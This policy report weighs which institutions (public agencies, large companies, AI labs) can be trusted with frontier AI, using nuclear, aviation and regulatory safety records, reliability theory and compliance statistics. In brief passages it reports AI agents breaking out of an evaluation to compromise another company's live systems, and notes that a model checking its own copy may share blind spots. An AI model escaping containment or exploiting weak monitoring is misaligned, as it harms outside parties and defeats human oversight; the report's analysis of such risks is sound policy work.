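# Which institutions can be trusted to develop high-risk technologies: public agencies, large companies and AI labs

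## The question and the institutions it concerns

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The small number of companies, or units of larger companies, that train these systems are called AI labs. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Other dangerous technologies developed under different arrangements. The US government paid for and owned the factories that made the first atomic bombs. Aircraft makers and oil companies are mostly private and work under regulators who can ground a fleet or close a well. Frontier AI could move towards government ownership or towards this kind of regulation, and by late 2026 many people wanted it to.

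The question is who should build frontier AI, given how public agencies, large companies and AI labs have handled dangerous technologies. The answer depends partly on their histories, but agencies and companies have accident records going back decades, while the labs' records cover only a few years. It also depends on how far lessons from reactors or airliners apply to software, which is a matter of judgement that the records alone can't settle.

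### What makes a technology high-risk

In this report, a technology is high-risk if it can cause rare but very large harm, if much of that harm would fall on people who neither run the technology nor agreed to live with it, and if its builders understand it so poorly beforehand that they discover some of the ways it can fail only when it does. Nuclear reactors, research on dangerous pathogens and deep-water drilling all meet this definition to some degree. Road traffic kills far more people but does not meet it, because the deaths occur a few at a time and regularly enough for insurers to price the risk.

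All of this makes an institution harder to trust. If disasters are rare, a careless operator can go for decades without one. If outsiders suffer most of the harm, the operator saves money by putting them at risk. And if nobody knows the failure modes, no regulator can write complete rules in advance, so safety depends heavily on the operator's judgement and candour.

One threshold for "very large" harm comes from the industry. Anthropic has shared a draft federal bill with members of Congress, which the law firm Baker Botts describes in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Under the draft, the government could seek to halt a model only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.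 In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) takes this as permission to kill or injure anyone below the threshold. That is unfair, since the threshold sets when the government could use an emergency power. But he is partly right, because the draft would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model, so none of them could order a halt when the risk is below the threshold.

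The figure is adequate as a rough minimum, but the upper estimate is far higher. Anthropic has warned that its technology could one day kill up to 8 billion people, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report in The Standard. Baker Botts finds no damage above $1 billion and no widespread deaths so far, based on the incidents that leading labs have disclosed. Frontier AI therefore counts as high-risk because of forecasts, some of them made by the firms that sell it. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that every major technological revolution brings calls for central management in the name of safety or jobs. That pattern is real, but it doesn't show whether a particular technology is dangerous, since people also called for central control of nuclear weapons.

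### Three kinds of institution

Four questions bring out most of what distinguishes an agency, a company and a lab.

| | Public agency | Large company | AI lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Taxpayers, through a budget that the legislature votes | Customers, shareholders and lenders | Investors and customers; sometimes the lab's own suppliers |
| Who can dismiss the leaders? | The president or minister who appointed them | The board, which shareholders elect | Usually a board, but control of the board differs from lab to lab |
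| Who bears the loss? | Taxpayers, and victims whom the state does not compensate | Shareholders and insurers up to a limit, then victims or the state | As for a large company |
| Who can order a stop? | The government of the day; the legislature, by cutting off money | Management, a court, or a regulator where the law gives it the power | Management; the state, by powers that it is still working out |

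The formal answers can mislead, for example about who can dismiss the head of an ordinary large company. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, on 12 November 2026, as the board reportedly prepared to remove him. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts that he returned eleven days later, after President Trump had lobbied the directors. The board had the power to dismiss him, but a politician with no seat on it changed the result.

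AI labs complicate the table further, and Anthropic has published enough to serve as an example. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a US company files before selling shares to the public, describes Anthropic as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial stake, generally elects and removes a majority of the board. The seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive and would have to work through the directors it elects. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule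 the trust. If he is right, the trust can check the founders only when the employees do not side with them.

A lab's supplier may also finance it and own its stock. Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and offers financing to help it pay to use that equipment. In November 2026 it also bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock, according to Zinner's newsletter article *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, put the future leases for computing and infrastructure in Anthropic's filing at $417 billion. Commitments this large affect safety because a lab has to keep selling what the rented computers produce, and every week of caution costs it money. A public agency is under a different pressure, to show results before the next budget, and that pressure isn't necessarily weaker.

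Legislatures have stopped public agencies' projects outright. In the early 1990s the US Department of Energy (DOE) began to build the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator with a planned cost of $4 billion, and Congress made the department terminate the project shortly after construction started. The United States has no equally clear way to stop an AI lab. A presidential order rules out mandatory licensing before a new model's release, as The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* explains. But in June 2026 the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from two of the company's models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company would switch the models off for all customers to comply. The order stopped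 people from using two finished models but did not stop anyone from training the next one, which would require a separate power.

### Owner, operator and overseer

A hazardous site can involve three separate bodies, so asking who runs it is often too imprecise. The owner holds the assets, the operator runs them from day to day, and the overseer checks the operator and can stop it. At Los Alamos, where scientists designed the first atomic bombs, the US government owned the land, buildings and equipment. The University of California ran the laboratory and supplied its managers and employees. A branch of the Army's Corps of Engineers managed the wider project, and in 1946 Congress created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission to take over the atomic programme.

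Los Alamos is a government-owned, contractor-operated facility, meaning the government owns it and pays a company or university to run it. The Department of Energy's *DOE Management and Operating Contracts Guide* (2025) traces this arrangement, which continued after the war, to the government's lack of the physicists and manufacturing engineers needed to make a bomb in the 1940s. By 1951 the Atomic Energy Commission had set down four principles for dividing the work. The contractor accepted that the commission was legally responsible for the programme. The commission accepted that the contractor was an established organisation with proven technical and administrative ability. The commission would have full access to information about the work and as much control over it as it found necessary. Within the law, the contractor would use its own initiative as far as possible.

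The last two principles conflict. An overseer with full access and unlimited control can stifle the initiative it is paying for, while a contractor with wide freedom can end up knowing far more about the hazards than the people checking its work. The principles leave that balance to be worked out in practice. In 1982 the US Supreme Court found that such contractors had "substantial autonomy" while remaining under the government's general direction, and that the usual legal terms for principals and agents hardly fit the relationship.

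Contractors have designed and produced every nuclear warhead in the American arsenal. Most federal laboratories have government staff, but the Energy Department runs only one of its laboratories directly, according to a presentation by Jefferson Lab, a physics laboratory that is itself run under contract. Some operators are also very hard to replace. An older list of contracts, the DOE Office of Science's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts*, shows that Stanford University had run one laboratory since 1962 and the Battelle Memorial Institute another since 1965, and that the department had never put either contract out to fresh competition. An owner's threat to replace an operator is less credible if the owner has not carried it out in sixty years.

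In the late 1950s Congress set up a system to indemnify the Atomic Energy Commission's contractors, and electricity companies that ran reactors, against claims from nuclear accidents. Few firms would do the work without this protection, but it also gives them less financial reason to be careful. Their overseer therefore has to make them take the precautions that fear of bankruptcy would otherwise have encouraged.

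These facilities complicate any comparison between public and private institutions. If a university's employees have an accident with the government's plutonium, in a building that the government owns and inspects, the accident should count against both the government and its contractor. Counting it against only one would make the comparison depend on how accidents are assigned.

The same distinctions help with AI. A lab may own its model and train it on rented computers, and much of the checking falls to the lab's own staff and board. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that the word "nationalisation" obscures the questions that matter most: who has custody of a model, who may release it, who gets access and who has the final say. A government could acquire several of these powers without owning any shares in the lab, and buying the shares would not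 necessarily transfer them.

### Three competences

People who call an institution "competent" with a dangerous technology may mean that it can build the technology, that it can prevent accidents, or that it can keep the technology from thieves, spies and people who would misuse it. For an AI lab, building means training a capable model. Preventing accidents means making sure the model does no serious damage on its own. Security means making sure that nobody steals the model's weights, the numbers that anyone with a copy can use to run it, and that nobody gets the model to help with a crime.

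People easily take praise for one of these qualities as evidence of the others. The Energy Department's guide defends the contractor model by citing Nobel prizes, warheads, submarine reactors and the wartime bomb, which it says was finished on an almost unimaginable schedule. This is good evidence that the model builds things, although the department has an interest in saying so. But Nobel prizes do not show that a laboratory handles plutonium carefully or keeps its secrets.

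The same laboratories did badly at protecting secrets. In March 1999 President Clinton asked his Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board to review security at the weapons laboratories. After 90 days, hundreds of documents and scores of interviews, its Special Investigative Panel wrote in the foreword to its report that for two decades the Department of Energy had embodied "science at its best and security of secrets at its worst" (PFIAB 1999). Intelligence advisers were always likely to judge security harshly, and "worst" is their opinion rather than a measurement. But the panel had no motive to flatter the science, so the contrast is hard to dismiss.

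Repairing one competence can also damage another. In 2000, after the scandal, the energy secretary asked a commission to look at science and security in the laboratories. *Science and Security at Risk*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that the commission's head expected to deal mainly with the security breaches and the department's harsh response to them, but found that the vitality of the science itself was also in danger. There is a similar choice with AI. Moving a lab's work into a secure facility might well protect the model weights, but it could drive away researchers and leave fewer outsiders able to notice that a model was behaving oddly. Anyone who proposes moving frontier AI to a different institution should have to say which competence the move would improve and how it would affect the other two.

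### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

AI labs now report serious incidents with their own models and ask the government for powers over those models, but they continue to race each other. Mowshowitz reads the share filing to mean that Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does. Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that it might be better if building artificial general intelligence (AGI) were a government project, though he thinks this unlikely on the current path. Ackerman wants the state to take over the companies, while the R Street Institute wants it to stay out. Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech's worst nightmare* (2026) reports that Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, suspects the labs of seeking closer ties with Washington to shift their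 legal liabilities. In an exit poll that Lau and colleagues cite, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice in the November elections. The Democrats, who won both houses of Congress, have not yet decided what to do about the issue.

Most people in this dispute argue from the disasters that suit their side. Opponents of state control can cite the secrets the Energy Department lost, and its supporters can cite oil spills and aircraft crashes. A fair reading of safety records has to allow for luck, differences in the amount of risky work, and unreported accidents. The fairest test after that is to compare public and private operators doing the same job. This report then covers the longer histories of agencies and companies, including what became of earlier industries' voluntary safety programmes, followed by the labs' short record of promises and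 of responses when their own models went wrong. The question of which institutions should develop frontier AI is worth asking only after reviewing this evidence and the powers that governments already have.

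## How to judge whether an institution can handle a dangerous technology

A fair judgement of an institution's safety has to consider smaller incidents and how the institution works on an ordinary day, as well as whether it has had a disaster, which is what people usually judge by. Even a careless operator can go for decades without a disaster, while smaller incidents happen often enough to count.

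### What to measure

The basic measure is the number of serious accidents per unit of risky activity, such as per flight or per reactor-year. An accident count alone is hard to interpret. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* cites US Navy figures of 776 naval aircraft destroyed in 1954 and seven in 2015. Naval flying almost certainly became much safer, but the two counts aren't enough to tell how much safer, because the Navy may have flown far fewer hours in 2015.

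Serious accidents are usually too rare to show whether an institution is good or just lucky. Five other measures help, although institutions can game all of them to some degree.

| Measure | What it shows | How an institution can game it |
|---|---|---|
| Serious accidents per unit of exposure | How often the worst outcomes occur for a given amount of risky work | Narrow the definition of "serious", or pad the exposure with easy work |
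| Near misses (events that could have become accidents and did not) | How close the institution comes to disaster, and whether staff look for trouble | Stop recording them, or report only trivial ones |
| Rule violations | Whether daily practice matches the written rules | Loosen the rules until practice complies |
| Time to detect and disclose a failure | Whether monitoring works, and whether managers share bad news | Start the clock late, for example when an internal inquiry ends |
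| Response to internal warnings | Whether information reaches people with the power to act | Hold a meeting, write a reply and change nothing |
| Stopping at a cost | Whether safety ever wins against money or a deadline | Announce a pause in work that had already stalled |

These measures cover security as well as accident prevention, because the theft of model weights or the leak of a pathogen also counts as a serious accident. They don't measure whether an institution can build the technology.

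How an institution responds to near misses is more informative than how many it records. A long list may mean that the institution is always close to disaster, or that its staff look hard for trouble and write down what they find. Cooke (2003) argues in *Learning from Incidents* that many disasters occurred because organisations ignored the smaller incidents that came before them. It is therefore useful to check whether a near miss led to a change in design or procedure, and whether the same thing then happened again.

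A low count of rule violations is reassuring only if the rules are strict enough to matter. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that an organisation can drift towards disaster even if it completes every safety process.

An institution's willingness to stop work at a loss probably deserves the most weight, because a careless institution would lose as much by stopping as a careful one and has less reason to accept the loss. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts found in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987) that on US aircraft carriers, even the lowest-ranked sailor on the flight deck had a duty to suspend operations on seeing danger, without asking a superior first. Officers might criticise the decision later, but they did not punish a false alarm. An outsider can test whether such a rule is real by asking when someone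 last used it and what happened to that person. Stopping after an accident counts for much less, since the institution may have had no choice.

### Why a clean record proves little

As keyhole surgery spread in the 1990s, some surgeons claimed that none of their patients had died or even suffered complications. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded them that if an event has not happened in n trials, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it also applies to rockets.

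The derivation is short. Suppose that every trial carries the same probability p of disaster and that the trials are independent. The chance of getting through n trials without a disaster is then (1 − p)ⁿ. As p rises, a clean run becomes less likely, and the upper bound is the value of p at which its chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. So np is about 3, and p is about 3/n.

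NASA's Space Shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss when *Challenger* broke apart in 1986. At 95% confidence, that record could not rule out a risk of disaster as high as 11.7% per flight, or about one in nine (1 − 0.05^(1/24)). A vehicle with a one-in-fifty chance of disaster on each flight would get through 24 flights 62% of the time.

Showing that a risk is very small takes a great deal of operating experience. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, mention that reactors of Chernobyl's design have a calculated average of 10,000 years between failures. Confirming that figure from experience alone would take about 30,000 reactor-years without a failure. Claims of very low risk for the most dangerous technologies therefore nearly always come from engineering models, and their reliability depends on how accurate those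 models are.

The bound is an upper limit, so it is a mistake to treat it as a best guess. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts should use everything they know when estimating a risk, and that it is better to be "candid than conservative". An engineer who has seen damaged seals come back from earlier flights, or who has tested the seals to destruction and found a wide margin, has evidence about the risk beyond the count of 24 flights.

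*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the rule of three is awkward for comparing records when one of them contains an accident, because people then mix methods. If one operator has had no accidents in 24 trials and another has had one in 1,000, it would be wrong to compare the first operator's upper limit on risk, 11.7%, with the second's observed rate of 0.1%. It would be just as wrong to prefer the first operator because its record is clean. Calculated the same way, the second operator's upper limit is about 0.5%, so its record is much better evidence of safety despite the accident.

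Estimating risk from a track record assumes that every trial carries the same risk. This is roughly true for a fleet of similar aircraft but false for AI labs, because their models keep getting more capable. Millions of harmless conversations with a model put a very low upper bound on the risk of another conversation like them, but they are little evidence of how safe a new model will be when it works unsupervised for days. If each release of a new frontier model should count as one trial, even 30 harmless releases would leave an upper bound of about 10% on the risk that the next one causes harm.

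### How records mislead

The rule of three also assumes that somebody would have noticed and recorded an accident. But a government agency can often classify an accident, and a company can often settle with the victims on condition that they keep quiet. For *The limits of safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan searched formerly classified archives on US nuclear weapons and found that the official histories left out crashes of bombers carrying thermonuclear bombs, so anyone relying on those histories would have counted too few accidents.

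Information can also be lost without anyone intending to hide it. On the aircraft carriers that Rochlin and colleagues studied, crews had to set the landing equipment for the weight of each incoming plane. If someone corrected a wrong setting in time, the error was "nonreportable", so nobody documented it. The Navy therefore had a good record of its accidents but hardly any record of how often only the last safeguard had prevented one.

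Institutions that report more incidents look worse. If one lab publishes forty incidents in a year and a similar lab publishes four, the second may be safer, or it may be less interested in finding incidents. Critics who attack the first lab for its higher count give both labs a reason to publish fewer. It is better to compare each lab's list with what outsiders discover independently. If journalists, victims or regulators keep finding incidents that are missing from a lab's list, its low count is a bad sign. Evaluators can also rely on outcomes that are hard to hide, such as deaths or the loss of an aircraft.

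Public agencies often get the hardest jobs, including some that no company could insure. If an agency that dismantles old plutonium plants has a higher accident rate than a company that runs new power stations, that doesn't show that companies are safer.

Writers on safety also tend to choose their cases by the outcome. Barkett and colleagues base their argument on the *Challenger* disaster, the Three Mile Island reactor accident and the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, partly because investigators had documented them thoroughly. They acknowledge that these cases show how organisations drift but not how often drift ends in failure. To know whether deadline pressure causes disasters, one would also have to study organisations that worked under the same pressure and had none. Research on successful organisations has a similar problem. Leveson and colleagues point out that finding a habit in organisations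 with good records doesn't prove that the habit produced those records.

Difference-in-differences is one remedy for some of these problems. This method compares the change in a group affected by an event with the change over the same period in an unaffected group. For example, a government might own twenty similar chemical plants, sell ten and keep ten. The figures below are invented.

| Serious accidents per 100 plant-years | Before the sale | After the sale | Change |
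|---|---|---|---|
| Ten plants that the government sold | 8 | 5 | −3 |
| Ten plants that it kept | 6 | 4 | −2 |
| Difference between the groups | 2 | 1 | −1 |

We can credit the sale with cutting accidents by only 1. Accidents at the sold plants fell by 3 (top row), but they also fell by 2 at the plants the government kept, perhaps because better equipment came on the market. A supporter who credited the sale with the full 3 would overstate its effect. Private plants still have more accidents than public ones, 5 against 4 (middle column), but an opponent couldn't blame the sale for that, because the sold plants were worse to begin with.

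Even this conclusion assumes that the two groups' accident rates would have changed by the same amount without the sale, which nobody can check directly. The assumption is more believable if the rates moved in parallel for years beforehand. It fails if the government sold its plants just after an unusually bad year, since their rates would probably have fallen anyway, or if the new owners simply report fewer accidents. With only twenty plants, a difference of 1 could also easily be chance.

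The method controls for differences between institutions, such as harder jobs or older buildings, as long as those differences stay constant over the period. It can't yet be applied directly to AI labs, because no government has taken over one leading American lab and left a similar one alone. The evidence has to come from other industries, and deciding how much of it applies to AI labs requires some theory of why accidents happen.

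### Whether accidents are inevitable

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the most pessimistic theory after the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve had stuck open. The operators had confusing and partly contradictory instrument readings, and acted on a mistaken understanding of what was happening inside the reactor.

Perrow argued that such accidents are inevitable in a system that has two properties. The first is interactive complexity, which means that parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't easily see. The second is tight coupling, which means that a failure in one part spreads to others before anyone can understand it and step in. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design, whoever runs it, though they may be very rare. He did not consider backup devices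 a reliable cure, because each one adds more parts that can interact. If Perrow is right, which institution runs such a system matters much less than whether it is built at all.

But Perrow's theory has trouble predicting which industries are dangerous. Leveson and colleagues observe that he classed aircraft and nuclear weapons as complex and tightly coupled, yet airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has gone off by accident. He put manufacturing among the simpler and looser systems, although refineries and chemical plants have many accidents. Perrow admitted that he might have inferred some of his classifications from a rough idea of how often each system failed, which would make the argument partly circular.

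Leveson and colleagues also argue that engineers largely choose how tightly a system is coupled. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors, limit how aircraft pass from one to the next and keep wide gaps between planes, so that a controller has time to correct a mistake. This is the most useful amendment to Perrow, because it lets us judge an institution by whether it pays for this kind of slack or removes it to save money.

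The optimistic theory came from the University of California, Berkeley. Roberts, Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin began the research in the mid-1980s, and the psychologist Karl Weick joined them soon afterwards, according to Roberts's *Advancing Organizational Reliability*. They studied high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous systems for long periods with far fewer serious accidents than the hazards would suggest. Their first examples were an electricity grid, air traffic control and aircraft carriers.

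When a plane lands on an aircraft carrier, it hooks a cable, and machinery below deck absorbs its momentum. The crew must set four separate engines correctly for each plane. Too heavy a setting can tear off the plane's hook, and too light a setting can let the plane roll off the end of the deck into the sea. By April 1987, the carrier *Enterprise* had logged 250,000 of these landings, which required about a million settings, with no recorded loss of an aircraft to a setting error. The rule of three therefore gives an upper limit of about three such errors per million settings. Rochlin and colleagues estimated the rate of uncorrected errors with serious consequences at about one in a million, based on what experienced crew members remembered from the whole fleet.

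The researchers traced this record to a few habits. One was deference to expertise. The ship had a steep hierarchy on paper, but during flight operations people argued and negotiated as near equals, and officers learned their jobs from long-serving sailors they outranked. Another was redundancy, with people checking one another. As many as a dozen people listened in on the settings for each landing, and crew members repeated them in two different places.

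Training never stopped, because almost the entire crew changed about every forty months. When the Navy cut just two weeks from one ship's preparation, the risks to people and equipment rose visibly. The crew also watched closely for small failures. Experienced sailors listened to the constant radio chatter for anything unusual and reacted almost at once. Weick and his colleagues later called this attitude a preoccupation with failure.

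Sagan tested the two theories on the US nuclear arsenal because it looked like the hardest case for Perrow's theory to explain. There had been no accidental detonation or accidental war, and nobody doubted that the military took the danger seriously. Sagan examined episodes including the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 and the crash of a bomber near Thule in Greenland in 1968. In each, he checked whether the factors central to the theories were present and whether they had affected safety.

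Sagan found a long series of close calls. Lost bombers carrying nuclear weapons had flown towards Soviet airspace and into the warning system. Air Force officers had tampered with missiles so they could launch them without orders. An unstable pilot had deliberately turned on both arming switches for the bombs on his plane. In *Limits of safety*, the abstract of a conference paper, Sagan gave three reasons why safety had limits. Extra safety devices often created hidden ways for several things to fail together, tight coupling spread failures quickly, and people protecting their own interests learned too little from near-accidents.

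The Thule crash illustrates the first of these. The Air Force kept a bomber circling near the early-warning radar there so that its crew could confirm whether an attack had destroyed the radar. This backup put nuclear bombs in the air close to the radar. If one had exploded in the crash, commanders might have mistaken the explosion for an attack on the radar.

La Porte and Rochlin replied in 1994 that Sagan had drawn a false dichotomy and attacked a straw man. They had some grounds for complaint, because their article on carriers had estimated an error rate and never claimed that it was zero. Schulman (2021), another high-reliability scholar, calls error a possibility in such organisations, "if not an ongoing fact of life". Leveson and colleagues add that Sagan's near misses may show either that the country was lucky or that its many layers of defence worked.

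Sagan's argument is still the stronger one on the point that matters for judging institutions. The organisation with the strongest reasons to be careful had more close calls than its official histories reported, and its members had reasons not to learn from them. Sixty years without an accidental detonation do not refute him, because that record is compatible with a risk as high as 5% a year. But he did not show that an organisation's practices make no difference. *Reconciliation can lead to better application* (2009), a rejoinder to Perrow, reports that he continued to hold that normal accidents are inevitable whatever practices an organisation follows. Even if an accident is inevitable, good practices could make the difference between it happening in ten years and in a thousand.

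### How organisations get used to danger

An institution that starts out careful may not stay careful. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the decision to launch *Challenger* and described what she called the normalisation of deviance, the gradual acceptance of warning signs because nothing has yet gone wrong. Engineers had seen erosion in the seals of the Shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights, and it seemed more acceptable each time the crew came home safely. The night before the launch, the engineers who feared the cold weather had to prove that flying was unsafe, when managers should have had to prove that it was safe.

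This account does not require anyone to have acted in bad faith. The people who approved the launch were experienced and sincerely believed that it was safe. For outsiders, the sincerity of an institution's leaders is therefore poor evidence of its safety, because an executive who has stopped seeing a danger will still describe the company as safe with complete conviction.

Barkett and colleagues list four mechanisms behind the drift. Production pressure makes caution look like an obstacle. Past success gives an institution false assurance about itself, which is the mistake the rule of three exposes. Structural secrecy can arise without deliberate concealment, when the division of work and the chain of command keep information from the people who could act on it. Finally, overseers lose their independence as they grow used to working with the organisation they are supposed to check.

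The evidence for normalised deviance is broad but weaker than it looks. Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found signs of it in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. But large organisations bend rules all the time, so after an accident an investigator can nearly always find a bent rule that seems to explain it. The idea would be more useful if people could use it to distinguish dangerous drift from sensible adjustment before an accident.

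Barkett and colleagues suggest that outsiders check what happened just before an institution revised its safety rules. Revisions should follow new safety information if the institution is learning, and competitive events, such as a rival's new product, if it is drifting. The test is crude, because both kinds of event often happen in the same month and a company can usually find a technical reason for a commercial decision. But outsiders can apply it using only public documents, without guessing at motives.

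### What carries over to frontier AI

Frontier AI meets few of the conditions in which researchers found high reliability. La Porte and Paula Consolini wrote that the people in these organisations knew almost everything technical about their work and that their processes had become relatively stable. Carrier aviation went through only a few major changes in nearly 75 years. AI labs replace their leading models within months, so experienced staff have worked mainly with systems that their lab has already retired.

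The models' failures are also poorly understood. An engineer can take a seal out of a rocket and measure the erosion, but Barkett and colleagues point out that with an AI system it is often unclear whether odd behaviour is a warning or normal for the system. This makes it hard for a lab's staff to be preoccupied with failure, since they may not recognise one.

AI labs can learn by trial and error more easily than older industries in some ways. A lab can run a model through vast numbers of simulated tasks before releasing it, whereas a nuclear operator can't deliberately cause repeated meltdowns to learn from them. Such tests help only if they resemble real use and stay contained. In July 2026, containment failed when OpenAI's agents broke out of an evaluation and compromised another company's live systems. Labs also can't learn anything useful by trial and error about a failure that is catastrophic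 the first time it happens.

The rule that let a junior sailor halt flight operations on an aircraft carrier could transfer quite well to AI labs. Leveson and colleagues explain that it worked because calling off a landing almost always moved the ship to a safer state, so the sailor did not need to understand the whole situation. Stopping a training run also rarely endangers anyone, though it wastes money, so a lab could give many employees the authority to do it. But a lab that stops may lose ground to its rivals, whereas carriers in peacetime could cancel flights without major consequences. Stopping a run also does not help once someone has stolen the model's weights and is running it elsewhere.

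The carriers' redundancy transfers badly to a lab that uses one copy of a model to check another, because both copies may share a blind spot and fail together. Checks by a differently trained model, or by people with enough time to read what the system did, would be closer to what the carriers had.

Even the word "reliability" can mislead, because a system can work as specified and still cause an accident. In 1999 NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander because the software mistook a false signal from the unfolding legs for a landing and shut off the engines. Leveson and colleagues stress that the legs and the software both worked as specified. An AI agent that completes every task it receives is reliable in the same sense, but it could do great damage if given a badly specified task. Schulman, writing about the Covid-19 pandemic, suggests that some fields are too uncertain for reliability to be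 the right standard. This may also be true of frontier AI.

Some recent work is more hopeful about borrowing from these organisations. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a code for researchers that includes public audits, outside criticism and exercises in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. It cites high-reliability research to support its claim that extreme rigour can prevent disasters. The proposals are sensible, but that research is weak support for them, because the organisations it studied thoroughly understood their technology as well as having rigorous habits.

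Barkett and colleagues argue that all four mechanisms of drift are already at work in AI labs. They cite competition between labs, confidence based on benchmark scores, the resignations of safety researchers, and labs writing and enforcing their own rules. They acknowledge that this evidence doesn't prove drift and would also fit organisations learning under difficult conditions. They also acknowledge that AI labs think about these dangers far more than NASA or Boeing did at a similar stage. Their paper gives good reasons to examine the labs closely, but it can't replace looking at what the labs did.

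### A checklist

These questions apply equally to agencies, companies and labs. The answers can't be added up into a score. Most of the evidence comes from the institution itself, so a bad answer on disclosure should lower confidence in all the other answers. If the owner, operator and overseer are different bodies, the questions should be answered separately for each.

1. How many serious accidents has the institution had for the amount of risky work it has done, and has it done enough of that work for the number to mean much?
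2. How does it compare with others doing the same job, after allowing for older equipment, harder tasks and different habits of reporting?
3. How quickly does it detect its own failures and tell the people at risk, and do outsiders keep finding accidents that it left out?
4. When its own staff gave a warning, did anything change, and what happened to the people who gave it?
5. Has it ever stopped or delayed something at real cost before an accident or a regulator forced it to?
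6. When it changed its safety rules, had it just learned something about the danger, or had a rival or a deadline just put it under pressure?
7. Does an overseer have the access, the expertise and the legal power to stop it, and has that overseer ever used the power?
8. Does the technology give a careful operator a chance, with small failures that come before large ones, time to step in and a safe way to stop?

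## Public and private operators compared on the same job

A public hospital and a private one run similar boilers under the same clean-air law, so comparing their violations gives better evidence about ownership than comparing the Department of Energy with BP. In most such comparisons of American power plants, hospitals, waterworks and sewage plants, public operators broke the rules more often, but the gaps were small. The studies reach different conclusions about whether regulators are more lenient with public operators. Other researchers have studied nuclear reactors before and after a change of owner, but their work mainly tests how owners respond to market prices, rather than the effect of state ownership.

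### Power plants, hospitals and waterworks

*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) makes the largest comparison. It uses records from the federal regulator, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), on 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011, and on 4,277 water utilities, each serving at least 10,000 people, from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the water utilities.

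They then estimated how much public ownership added to a facility's violations. They adjusted for the facility's size, its violations the year before, its recent dealings with regulators, the income and ethnic make-up of the surrounding county, and differences between states and years.

| Outcome | Public operators compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Power plants and hospitals out of compliance with clean-air law | 9% more likely | Yes |
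| Power plants and hospitals with high-priority violations | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Health violations at water utilities | 14% more | Yes |
| Monitoring violations at water utilities | 29% more | Yes |
| Any sanction for plants and hospitals that broke clean-air law | 1% less likely | No |
| A fine for plants and hospitals that broke clean-air law | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action against water utilities that broke the law | 3% less likely | No |

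The clean-air percentages are relative increases, so the absolute differences are smaller. About 11% of the plants and hospitals were out of compliance in a typical year, so a 9% increase means about one more facility in every hundred. About 5% were high-priority violators, which fail to meet core obligations and often keep failing, and public ownership again added about one facility in every hundred.

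A facility's compliance history mattered far more than its ownership. Being out of compliance one year raised the estimated chance of being out of compliance the next by 52 percentage points. Some of that increase probably comes from faults that were never repaired. Even so, last year's violations would be a much better guide than ownership to which plants are risky.

The water results are stronger. A utility commits a health violation when a contaminant exceeds the legal limit or it fails to use a required treatment. It commits a monitoring violation when its staff miss samples, analyse them badly or report late. The gap between public and private operators was widest for monitoring violations, which Konisky and Teodoro consider the better test of management because a dirty river can cause a health violation no matter who runs the utility. A missed sample harms nobody by itself, but a utility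 that doesn't test its water won't know when the water becomes dangerous.

These figures compare different facilities and do not follow any facility through a change of owner, so they leave open the possibility that governments own the harder cases. Konisky and Teodoro acknowledge that public agencies are often providers of last resort. Their control for county poverty deals with part of this problem, but their only measure of a water system's age was whether it first appeared in federal records after 1981, a poor guide to the state of its pipes. When they widened the clean-air sample to every type of facility in the federal reporting system, the gap between public and private owners was no longer statistically significant. They plausibly attribute this to how much the facilities differed.

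In a 2008 analysis of drinking-water violations, Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec concluded that ownership made little difference, other things being equal. Konisky and Teodoro respond that those results do show several differences between public and private ownership, and broadly match their own after allowing for the different methods. If two teams can read similar data so differently, the effect of ownership is probably not very large.

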